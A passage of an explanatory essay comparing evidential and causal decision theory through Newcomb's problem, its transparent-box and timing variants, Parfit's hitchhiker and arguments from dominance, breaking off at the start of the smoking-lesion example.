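# Evidential decision theory, time and knowledge: should a choice depend on what the agent already knows?

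## Two theories of choice and two standpoints for judging it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the result. Under its best-known rules, she lists the acts open to her and the ways the world might be, weights the value of each possible result by its probability, and performs the act with the highest total. Evidential decision theory and causal decision theory both follow this procedure and differ only in which probabilities they use. An evidential agent asks how well she should expect things to go, given that she performs the act. She treats the act as evidence, which can be about anything she does not yet know, including things that happened long ago. A causal agent asks what the act would bring about and leaves her opinion about everything else as it was.

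An exchange on the discussion site LessWrong considered whether the evidential agent's attitude to the past makes sense. In August 2012 a user named aaronde posted *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory*, a defence of the theory in its plainest version. The post addressed the objection that the theory is inconsistent over time, since an evidential agent may form a plan, learn something, and then no longer want to carry the plan out. In answer, aaronde argued that an agent able to modify itself, such as a self-modifying AI, would precommit. It would bind itself in advance, in one blanket commitment, to whatever was good news at that point. A commenter objected that the commitment would cover only problems that had not already started, and was asked in reply what "already started" means to an agent that doesn't care about causation. Such an agent will act to control events that have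 already happened, as long as it does not know how they turned out. A few comments later, after an example about a traveller who has had his ride and still owes the driver (Parfit's hitchhiker), one participant concluded that the matter depends on what the agent already knows, not on what happens first. The same participant doubted that this was "a bug, rather than a feature" for an agent that can make any precommitment it likes.

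"Control" is a loose word here, because nothing the agent does alters the past. But her act can be evidence about the past, and under the evidential rule that is enough to give her a reason for or against the act.

### Probability given an act

The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A (which must be above zero). In the LessWrong post's example, a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on four, but a 1/3 chance given that it lands on an even number.

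Conditionalisation turns this into a rule for learning. When the agent learns a fact, she adopts her earlier probabilities conditional on that fact. If a friend looks at the die and reports an even number, her probability for a four rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and her probability for "even" rises to 1. Once a fact has probability 1 for her, no further evidence can change that probability. Her own acts are further evidence, so they can change her probabilities for facts she doesn't know, but not for facts she has learned.

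Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Suppose her probability of passing is 90% given that she studies and 20% given that she doesn't. Then studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She is better off not having studied whether she passes (5 beats 1) or fails (−2 beats −8), but this is a bad argument against studying, because studying makes a pass more likely.

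The student mistakenly treated "pass" and "fail" as independent of her choice. Independence can be probabilistic or causal. Two facts are probabilistically independent for an agent if learning one would not change her probability for the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. Neither kind of independence holds in the student's case, so it doesn't matter which one she should have checked. Schwarz presents the choice between them as the point where the two theories divide. Evidential decision theorists hold a probability fixed across the agent's options only if there is probabilistic independence, while causal decision theorists require causal independence. Each side thinks the other is repeating something like the student's mistake.

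### Both rules in one notation

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two rules so that the disagreement shows up in a single term. They follow J. D. Gallow in splitting each possible state of the world into two parts. C stands for the factors that the agent's act influences. K stands for all the others. Let u(K, C, A) be how good things are for her if she performs act A and those factors obtain, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

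> Evidential value of A = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)
>
> Causal value of A = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

Both agents use the same inner sum to work out what an act is likely to lead to, given the facts they cannot affect. For the outer weights, an evidential agent uses the probability of each K given that she performs A, while a causal agent uses the unconditional probability of K, which is the same for every act.

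The two rules therefore agree whenever the act is not evidence about K, since Pr(K | A) then equals Pr(K). This is true of most everyday choices. The student's exam result belongs to C, so both rules recommend the same choice unless her willingness to study is a sign of something else she cares about. The rules can disagree only if the act is evidence about some fact it does not influence.

Isaacs and Levinstein argue against the evidential rule, but they concede that either weighting can seem right, depending on one's mood. It can seem strange to let an act change the weight that K gets when the act has no effect on K. But it can also seem that someone who wants to know how well she will do if she performs A should look only at worlds where she performs A, and the probability of K in those worlds is Pr(K | A).

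Schwarz traces the two attitudes to two ways of supposing something. Suppose a historian considers the possibility that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If she treats this as a discovery and adds it to everything else she believes, she will infer that something prevented Hitler from using them, because she knows that he didn't. If she asks instead what would have happened had the German programme succeeded, she will probably conclude that he would have used them. The evidential agent supposes her acts in the first way, as discoveries about the actual world, while the causal agent supposes them in the second way, as changes to it.

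### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already predicted which she will do. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing if the predictor foresaw two-boxing. The agent knows all this but not what the prediction was, and she cares only about the money.

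| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The contents of the opaque box belong to K, because the predictor filled it or left it empty before the agent chose. Her choice is strong evidence about those contents all the same. Given that she one-boxes, the probability of the million is 0.99, and given that she two-boxes it is 0.01. The evidential values are therefore:

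> One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
>
> Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing therefore has a much higher evidential value than two-boxing, so the evidential agent takes one box. With these prizes, she would do the same with any predictor whose accuracy is above 50.05%.

The causal agent assigns some probability p to the million being in the box. Since she holds p fixed across both options, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whether she is nearly certain that the box is empty (as she should be, if she expects to follow her own rule) or nearly certain that it is full.

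Both agents understand the set-up and calculate correctly. They agree on how reliable the predictor is and on what caused what. Schwarz reports that after more than fifty years of debate, philosophers are not close to agreeing on which agent is right.

### Plans, commitments and standpoints

The LessWrong discussion added the idea that an agent might settle her choices ahead of time by adopting a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to every piece of information she might receive. For example, a doctor might decide, before taking a patient's temperature, whether to give a drug if there is a fever and whether to give it if there isn't. She has four policies to choose from: always give the drug, never give it, give it only if there is a fever, or give it only if there isn't.

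A policy does not force anyone to stick to it. The doctor can still read the thermometer and change her mind. A precommitment is an act that removes this freedom by fixing a later choice so that the agent cannot depart from it. Writing about Newcomb's problem on his weblog, Schwarz calls this "binding", a term he borrows from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. On his account, the later self executes the plan like an automaton and no longer decides anything on the basis of what she then knows and wants.

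We can judge an agent's choice from two standpoints. Judging it ex ante means asking which plan was best before she learned some piece of information. Judging it ex post means using the information she has when she acts. Both terms are relative to a particular piece of information, so noon can be ex post with respect to the morning's news and ex ante with respect to the afternoon's.

An ex post judgement assesses a choice by what the agent knows, not with full hindsight. In a case from Schwarz's textbook, miners are in one of two shafts, and an agent who doesn't know which can block one shaft or leave both open. Blocking the shaft they are in would be best given all the facts, but blocking neither is arguably best given what she knows. From the ex post standpoint, she therefore can't be criticized for failing to block the right shaft.

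In ordinary cases the two standpoints lead to the same choice. Before the doctor takes a reading, the value of her policy is an average over the readings she might get. She maximises that average by choosing the best act for each reading separately, so the best plan is also what she would want to do after reading the thermometer. This reasoning assumes that what she plans to do in one case has no bearing on how likely that case is, or on how things go for her in the others. The assumption fails if a predictor responds to her plan. The best plan may then include an act that looks like a pure loss once she has the information, and she has to decide which standpoint counts. On the policy-first view, she should follow the policy that was best before she had the information, even if she never committed herself to it.

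### The order of events, of causes and of learning

"Before" and "after" can refer to the order of events in time, the order of cause and effect, or the order in which a given agent learns about events. The LessWrong commenters were partly talking past each other because of this ambiguity. The three orders usually agree, since people learn about events after they happen and affect only future events, so it's natural to conflate them. The shortest description of time in the essay *Saving Time* is that time is causality, and the same passage describes learning and commitment as both taking place in time.

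The past and what the agent knows can differ, though. If someone tossed a coin yesterday and kept it covered, the agent may not know how it landed, yet she can already know the dates of next year's solar eclipses. She cannot influence either. Isaacs and Levinstein call the K factors "upstream", which suggests the past, but they explain that they only mean "not downstream", so K includes both the eclipses and the coin's result.

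Neither formula mentions when events happen. The causal agent holds fixed whatever she cannot affect, which includes the whole past only because causes don't run backwards. The evidential agent treats as closed whatever she already knows. If she hasn't learned how yesterday's coin toss landed, the result is still open for her, while next year's eclipses are closed because she already knows when they will occur.

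In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent's preference can depend on when she judges the choice. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. If she can bind herself to one-boxing on Sunday and the predictor will take account of it, both theories favour doing so, which Schwarz calls uncontroversial. She can still affect the prediction on Sunday, so even a causal agent counts the likely million as a result of binding herself. By Tuesday, a causal agent who hasn't bound herself prefers to take both boxes. She has learned nothing about the contents since Sunday, but she can no longer affect the prediction. An evidential agent wants one box on both days, and would change her mind only if she saw inside the opaque box before choosing.

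## How the evidential verdict follows knowledge and ignores dates

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted when the agent chooses, and she doesn't know what he did. We can find out which of these facts matters to an evidential agent by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

### Moving the prediction to tomorrow

Suppose the agent chooses today, and tomorrow the predictor makes his forecast and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. She still knows that he is right 99% of the time, so the evidential values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and she takes one box.

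A causal agent also needs to know whether her choice can affect what the predictor does tomorrow. Suppose he works only from a questionnaire she filled in last month, and nobody tells him what she chose. Then her choice does not affect the contents, even though they lie in the future, and she takes both boxes as before.

The philosopher David Lewis was a two-boxer, and he too thought the date inessential. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) noted that we credit new theories with predicting phenomena that people have already observed, so a prediction need not come in advance. Making it early is one good way to ensure that the choice can't influence it, but a prediction made during or after the choice would do just as well if the choice had no effect on it. Lewis then argued that no prediction is needed at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome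 could warrant one, such as the behaviour of a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament. Another person in the same position can serve as a rough replica, which turns the problem into the prisoner's dilemma. There, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did. Lewis doesn't specify which of the two chooses first.

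Suppose now that the predictor fills the box tomorrow, after watching a recording of the agent's choice, and that he misreads one recording in a hundred. The evidential values stay at $990,000 and $11,000, but the causal values change because the agent's choice now helps cause the contents. In Isaacs and Levinstein's notation, the contents have moved from K, the factors she doesn't influence, to C, the factors she does. The causal rule uses the probability of C given the act, so the causal agent calculates the same two values and takes one box.

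This move does not change the evidential sum. By the definition of conditional probability, multiplying Pr(K | A) by Pr(C | K and A) gives Pr(K and C | A), the probability of the whole situation given the act. The total is therefore the same wherever one draws the line between the factors that the act influences and the rest.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, described an agent who doesn't know whether the predictor has already moved or will wait, observe her choice, and then put in the million if and only if she took one box. He moves first about half the time. A second predictor, with an excellent record of foreseeing both the first one's behaviour and hers, tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or she will take one box and he has already moved. An evidential agent takes one box, since one-boxing goes with the million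 whether the predictor moves before or after her choice. Bostrom's causal agent keeps reversing her decision. If she expects to take both boxes, she concludes that the predictor will wait to see her choice, so one box would be better. If she expects to take one, she concludes that he has already moved, so both would be better.

With these prizes, the circle arises only if the second predictor is very reliable. If the first predictor waits, one-boxing earns $999,000 more than two-boxing. If he has already moved, it earns $1,000 less. A causal agent therefore prefers one box unless she is more than 99.9% sure that he has moved. If the second predictor were right only 99% of the time, a causal agent who expected to one-box could keep preferring one box. Even then, her choice would depend on how likely she thinks each timetable is, unlike the evidential agent's.

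### Letting the agent see the contents

With the original dates restored, the predictor acted yesterday and the agent chooses today, but both boxes are now transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if he predicted that she would take just that box upon seeing the money in it.

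If she sees the million, taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,001,000. If she sees an empty box, taking one gets her nothing and taking both gets her $1,000. The evidential agent and the causal agent each take both boxes whatever they see.

The evidential agent changes her mind because her acts can't be evidence about a fact that she has already learned. To derive this, let F be the fact that the box is full, and suppose that she has seen the money, so that Pr(F) = 1. The probability that the box is empty is then 0, and the probability that it is empty *and* she performs some act A can't be higher than that. So all of A's probability lies where the box is full:

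> Pr(F | A) = Pr(F and A) / Pr(A) = Pr(A) / Pr(A) = 1

This is true of every act she has some chance of performing. If she has seen an empty box, the same reasoning gives 0 for every act. Either way, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and the two options differ only by the visible thousand. The derivation doesn't depend on when the predictor filled the box or how good he is.

The predictor is still skilled in the transparent problem, but his skill no longer makes the agent's act evidence about the money. MacDermott and colleagues trace the connection between act and money with a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's decision rule shapes both her act and the prediction, and the prediction settles whether she gets the million. In the ordinary problem, her act is evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money. In the transparent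 problem, her act is still evidence about what sort of agent she is, but she learns nothing more about the money from it because she can already see what the predictor did.

If the predictor never erred, an agent who saw the million would have zero probability of taking both boxes, so calculating the value of that choice would mean dividing by zero. A predictor who errs one time in a hundred avoids this problem because every combination of box contents and choice remains possible.

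Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a transparent-box case from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). In this case, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that the agent will take one box. This differs from the earlier rule for agents whose choice would depend on whether they see a full or an empty box. The table shows what each policy earns if the predictor is right.

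| Policy | Million goes in if he predicts one-boxing upon seeing it | Million goes in if he predicts that she will take one box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, whatever she sees | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000, if he is stingy |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $0 | No correct prediction is possible |

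Under the second rule, an agent who would take one box if it were full and both if it were empty makes either prediction come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor then leaves the box empty. He excludes any agent whose dispositions would make every prediction false. Evidential and causal agents take both boxes whatever they see, and under either rule they can expect to leave with $1,000. An evidential agent who knows this in advance may want to commit herself before she looks, or even to pay not to look.

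Many one-boxers don't switch to two-boxing when the boxes are transparent, as the evidential agent does. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that when he taught the problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with both boxes transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the predictor puts in the million. That argument is about what it would be good to have committed to, and what the agent can see plays no part in it. So someone who takes one box in the ordinary problem need not be an evidential decision theorist, and asking what they would do in the transparent version is a good way to tell whether they are.

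### How much does she need to know?

People are never quite certain of what they see, since the money might be counterfeit or the glass might be a screen. If the evidential verdict changed only at a probability of exactly 1, it might never change for a real person.

To see where it does change, make the second box opaque again and let a friend look inside and tell the agent "full" or "empty". The friend sometimes makes mistakes, but how often he does so depends only on what is in the box, and not on what the agent is going to do. In technical terms, his report is independent of her act given the contents. (If he were guessing from her character, as the predictor does, the calculation below would not apply.)

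The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, L: how many times more likely the friend is to say "full" when the box is full than when it is empty. A friend who is wrong one time in a hundred, whichever is the case, has an L of 0.99/0.01 = 99. On hearing the report, the agent multiplies her odds that the box is full by L. Before the report, these odds are 99 to 1 given that she one-boxes and 1 to 99 given that she two-boxes. Afterwards they are 99L to 1 and L to 99. As probabilities:

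> Pr(full | one box, report) = 99L / (99L + 1)
>
> Pr(full | both boxes, report) = L / (L + 99)
>
> Gap between them = 9,800L / ((99L + 1)(L + 99))

The expected payoff of one-boxing is $1,000,000 times the probability that the million is in the opaque box, given that the agent takes one box. The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000,000 times the probability that the million is there, given that the agent takes both, plus $1,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000.

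| How often the friend is wrong | L | Pr(full), given one box | Pr(full), given both boxes | Evidential advantage of one-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $979,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | $498,898 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.99999 | 0.9098 | $89,154 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.999999 | 0.9902 | $8,803 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | 0.9999999 | 0.9990 | −$11 |

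In the first row, the friend is no more reliable than a coin toss, so the agent faces the ordinary problem. In the second, he is exactly as reliable as the predictor. If she takes both boxes, the friend and the predictor disagree about the contents, and their evidence cancels out, leaving her with a probability of 0.5. They agree if she takes only one, so her choice makes a great difference to what she should expect, and she still takes one box.

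The switch comes when L reaches about 98,900, which means the friend makes about one mistake in 98,900 reports. By then, an agent who thought herself equally likely to choose either way would be about 99.999% sure that the box was full. But the calculation doesn't depend on how likely she thinks each choice is, because it uses only probabilities given an act.

Her act changes abruptly at the threshold, but the advantage of one-boxing shrinks smoothly on the way there, and the two options are worth almost the same near it. Seeing the contents for certain is the limit in which L grows without bound and the gap goes to zero. So the verdict in the transparent case holds even if perception is fallible, as long as she can see the contents clearly.

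The threshold also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If he were right 99.9% of the time, L would have to reach about 998,000, because the agent would need stronger evidence before her choice added little to what she already knew.

A report of "empty" has the same effect, since replacing L by 1/L leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose a friend who is wrong one time in a thousand looks into the box that may hold the million and reports that it is empty. The probability that it holds the million is then about 0.09 if the agent one-boxes and about 0.00001 if she two-boxes. One-boxing is worth $90,164 and two-boxing $1,010, so an evidential agent leaves the thousand dollars behind even though her friend has told her the other box is empty. A causal agent takes both boxes at every value of L.

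Lewis reaches the same threshold through reliability, which he measures by averaging the probability that the process predicts correctly given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it does so given that she doesn't. The evidential rule favours declining the thousand when this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, so the threshold for these prizes is 0.5005. The gap equals twice the average minus one, so this is equivalent to a gap above 0.001. When a trustworthy friend says "full", the predictor was probably wrong if the agent takes both boxes, and the average falls towards one half.

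### Learning about the future

Suppose the predictor will fill the box tomorrow, using last month's questionnaire, and an infallible oracle tells the agent today that the box will be full. The derivation above applies without change. The probability of the million is 1 whatever she does, so she takes both boxes.

Learning about the future can also have the opposite effect, as in a betting case that Meacham takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and the Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70. Both theories recommend betting on the Yankees.

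Before the agent bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If he says she will win, the evidential agent compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox, so she bets on the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she compares losing $2 on the Yankees with losing $1 on the Red Sox, so she again bets on the Red Sox. A causal agent bets on the Yankees throughout, because she learns nothing from the announcement about what will influence the game.

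Before the announcement, the agent's bet was no evidence about who would win the game, and her probability for a Yankees victory was 0.9 whichever way she bet. Once she knows that she will win the bet, her choice of team is evidence about the result, because whichever team she bets on will win. An evidential agent's verdict depends on what she would learn from her act beyond what she already knows, and new knowledge can increase or reduce that.

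### Parfit's hitchhiker

The traveller from the LessWrong exchange first appeared in Parfit's (1984) discussion of self-interest in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver is a stranger. He can't pay the stranger on the spot, so he promises him a great reward for driving him home. But Parfit can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

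Parfit argues that a man who is never self-denying can't get home by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. If he could make that decision, the description "never self-denying" wouldn't fit him. It would have been better for him to be trustworthy. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory that we have most reason to do whatever is best for ourselves, because the theory implies that the man should acquire a different disposition if he can, not that he should be never self-denying.

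In the version that decision theorists discuss, the driver is a predictor and the traveller's life is at stake. He rescues her only if he predicts that she will pay him, say, $1,000 once they reach town, and he can't make her pay. The online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* compares this to the transparent Newcomb problem, assuming the traveller values her life at $1,000,000. Rescue corresponds to the full box, and keeping the fare corresponds to taking the extra thousand. The driver doesn't have to be infallible, because on these figures being the kind of person who pays is worth the fare if it raises her chance of rescue by at least a tenth of a percentage point.

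Now suppose that she has reached a cash machine. She knows that he rescued her, so the probability of the rescue is 1 whether she pays or not. Paying leaves her with the equivalent of $999,000 and refusing leaves her with $1,000,000, so the evidential agent refuses. The causal agent also refuses, because paying now can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. A driver who is a good predictor foresees both refusals and drives on. In one respect these agents are worse off than they would be with transparent boxes, because an agent who finds the second box empty can still take the thousand, while a traveller left behind never reaches the cash machine.

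The two agents refuse for different reasons, and a small change to the story makes them choose differently. Suppose the traveller faints by the roadside and wakes in the dark, unable to tell whether she is in the back of the car or still on the sand. She can send the driver $1,000 from her phone. He has already decided whether to take her by predicting whether she would pay in this situation, and his predictions are right 99% of the time. The causal agent declines, because paying can't affect what he did. For the evidential agent, paying is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $989,000 and declining is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so she pays. If the light of a street lamp then shows her that she is in the car while she can still cancel the payment, she will cancel it.

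## The causal case that this is a flaw

When the street lamp shows the traveller that she is in the car, she learns nothing new about what her payment can do, because it could never affect the driver's decision. A causal theorist concludes that paying was never a means of being rescued, and only gave her good news about a decision the driver had already made. In *Causal decision theory*, which first appeared in 1981, Lewis (1988) accused the evidential rule of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He granted that the rule is simple and powerful, and that it gives the right answer whenever the causal relations are right for it, as they very often are, but he thought that even then the full story is causal.

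### What an act would bring about

Gibbard and Harper begin with a question that anyone might ask when weighing a major decision: what would happen if I did this? Gibbard and Harper have the agent consider, for each act, sentences of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula, in which D(S) is the desirability of outcome S:

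> U(A) = Σ_S Pr(if she were to do A, S would result) × D(S)

In Newcomb's problem, "If I were to take one box, I would get a million" is true if the opaque box is full and false if it is empty. The agent's probability for this sentence is therefore her probability that the box is full. Taking one box would be evidence for the sentence but wouldn't make it true.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow treats this theory and those of Lewis, Joyce and several others as versions of a single view. On every version, the agent should maximise the expected desirability of what her act would bring about, though the versions differ over how to calculate it. Gallow's example has two boxes, Lefty and Righty. Each holds $100 if a predictor foresaw yesterday that the agent would take Lefty, and $10 if he foresaw that she would take Righty. She is certain that he was right. Taking Lefty is therefore better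 news by $90, and an evidential agent would pay up to that much to take it. A causal agent is indifferent, because both boxes hold the same amount.

According to Gallow, anyone drawn to Lefty is confusing control over what to believe with control over what is true. As the agent leans towards Lefty, she becomes more confident that the boxes hold $100. This gives her some control over her own confidence but none over the money.

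This may explain why some people choose Lefty, but an evidential agent need not be confused in this way. She can admit that she has no control over the money and still deny that only control can give her a reason to act. To persuade her, a causal theorist needs an argument that starts from a premise she already accepts.

### Dominance

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, introduced the problem to philosophers who mostly knew decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's evidential form. According to *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissue of *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick presented it as a collision between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. One act dominates another if it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. The argument for two-boxing runs as follows:

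1. The opaque box is either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change which.
2. In either case, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one.
3. She should not choose an act that another act dominates.
4. So she should take both boxes.

Step 3 needs a restriction, because without one it implies that the student should not study for her exam. Dominance reasoning is reliable only if the states are independent of the acts. The contents of the box are causally independent of the agent's choice, but not probabilistically independent of it. The argument therefore works if causal independence is enough, but step 3 doesn't apply if dominance requires probabilistic independence.

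An evidential agent can also draw up a table of her own, with states that meet her standard:

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever act she performs, so the states "he is right" and "he is wrong" are probabilistically independent of her choice. Neither act dominates the other, and the weighted averages are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist will object that the agent does influence whether the predictor is right, because his forecast is already fixed and her choice makes it correct or incorrect. Each side's table uses states that the other side's independence rule excludes, and the principle of dominance doesn't determine which rule to use.

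A different case challenges the causal rule. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes that the past determines what she does but that she is still free. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that causes her to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suzie can't affect yesterday, and Bet 1 is $9 better either way, so by the causal rule she should take it. But she loses $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false, and wins $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true.

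A causal theorist can repeat that, given how yesterday actually was, Bet 1 was worth $9 more. That's harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because Suzie can be certain that she will lose if she takes Bet 1. The case counts against requiring only causal independence, but it doesn't show that probabilistic independence is the right requirement.

### The informed friend

Suppose a friend helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in the opaque one, and has agreed to signal whether the agent would do better to take one box or both. In the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* of his textbook, Schwarz points out that the agent can work out the signal in advance. The friend will recommend taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, because the agent gets a thousand more by taking both in either case. The agent can therefore follow the advice without looking at the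 signal, and should take both boxes even if there is no friend.

This adds to the dominance argument. Expected value is a tool for people who don't know which act is best in light of all the facts. The agent in the miners case has to weigh the risks because she doesn't know where the miners are, but the agent in Newcomb's problem already knows which act is best in that sense. If weighing is supposed to approximate that act, it's odd to go on weighing and then choose the other one.

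Evidential decision theorists reply that the friend has seen the contents and the agent hasn't. For the friend, the probability of a full box is 1 or 0 whatever the agent does, so the choice only affects whether the agent gets the visible thousand. But the friend would recommend both boxes in either case, so the recommendation gives the agent no information about the contents. The agent's choice is still strong evidence about them, and the agent should still expect about $11,000 from taking both boxes. The earlier calculation was different because that friend said "full" or "empty", and a sufficiently reliable report gave the agent enough evidence to change her choice.

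The miners case doesn't give the evidential agent a second reply to this argument. It suggests that an agent may sometimes do what she knows an informed adviser would reject, since leaving both shafts open is arguably right even though an adviser who knew where the miners were would never recommend it. But the rescuer doesn't know which shaft the adviser would name, and a wrong guess could be disastrous. In Newcomb's problem the agent doesn't have to guess, because her friend would name the same act in either case. The evidential agent therefore has to rely on her first reply and say that an act can be the wrong choice even if she knows that it is the best one in light of all the facts.

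### Reversing on either piece of news

An evidential agent would take both boxes whether she learned that the opaque box was full or that it was empty. She knows that it is one or the other, but until she learns which, she takes only the opaque box. The causal theorist thinks this is incoherent, because if she would prefer the same act whichever answer she received, she shouldn't need the answer before preferring it.

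The argument relies on what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. If an agent would prefer A to B on learning that some fact holds, and would also prefer A to B on learning that it doesn't, then she should prefer A to B before she finds out. We can see when an evidential agent will obey this principle by splitting the value of an act into two parts. Let F be the fact that the box is full, and V the value of performing an act when F does or doesn't hold:

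> Value of A = Pr(F | A) × V(A and F) + Pr(not F | A) × V(A and not F)

Both V terms are $1,000 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing. If the probabilities were the same for both acts, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead. But a full box is far more probable given one-boxing, and that difference outweighs the extra $1,000. The evidential rule therefore satisfies the sure-thing principle whenever the act is no evidence about the fact, but can violate it otherwise.

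The causal theorist also needs to restrict the principle. If the student learned that she will pass, she would rather not study, and the same is true if she learned that she will fail. But she should still study, because studying affects whether she passes. Both sides therefore accept exceptions to the principle, and the question is again what independence requires.

One-boxing has a drawback that a table of payoffs may not show. The one-boxer knows in advance that when she opens the opaque box, she will wish she had taken both. Normally, knowing this would be a warning sign. The evidential agent can answer that she will have this wish only once she knows whether the million is there. When she chooses, she doesn't yet know, and her choice makes a great difference to what she should expect to find.

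*Egan and Agents* tries to restate the objection in terms that an evidential agent could accept. To compare her options, she must treat each act as evidence about the box. Supposing that she takes both suggests that the box is empty, which misleads her if it is full, and supposing that she takes one suggests that it is full, which misleads her if it is empty. She can therefore know before she chooses that one of the two suppositions is misleading. The paper proposes that in such cases she should pretend that the box is equally likely to be full given either act, which would lead her to take both.

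It isn't clear that this exposes a mistake. A sore throat is evidence of a cold, and its absence is evidence against one. If a patient has a cold, the absence of a sore throat would have misled her, but she was still right to plan to draw a different conclusion in each case. *Egan and Agents* replies that a patient relies only on the evidence she actually gets, while a person making a choice relies on both suppositions. That is true, but the evidential agent uses each supposition only to estimate what to expect if she performs the corresponding act. This difference counts against her only if both estimates should hold the contents of the box fixed, which is the causal view.

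### Acting on symptoms

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle the matter. In a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing (cited in Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*). Causal theorists have therefore looked for cases without a predictor where the evidential recommendation seems plainly wrong.

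The best known of these uses an idea that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s. Schwarz recounts how they responded to the news that smokers had much higher rates of cancer. They suggested that smoking didn't cause the disease, and that some people had genes that caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. The companies hoped that anyone who believed this would carry on smoking. Schwarz's example assigns the following values to the possible results:

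| | No cancer | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Don't smoke | 0 | −10 |

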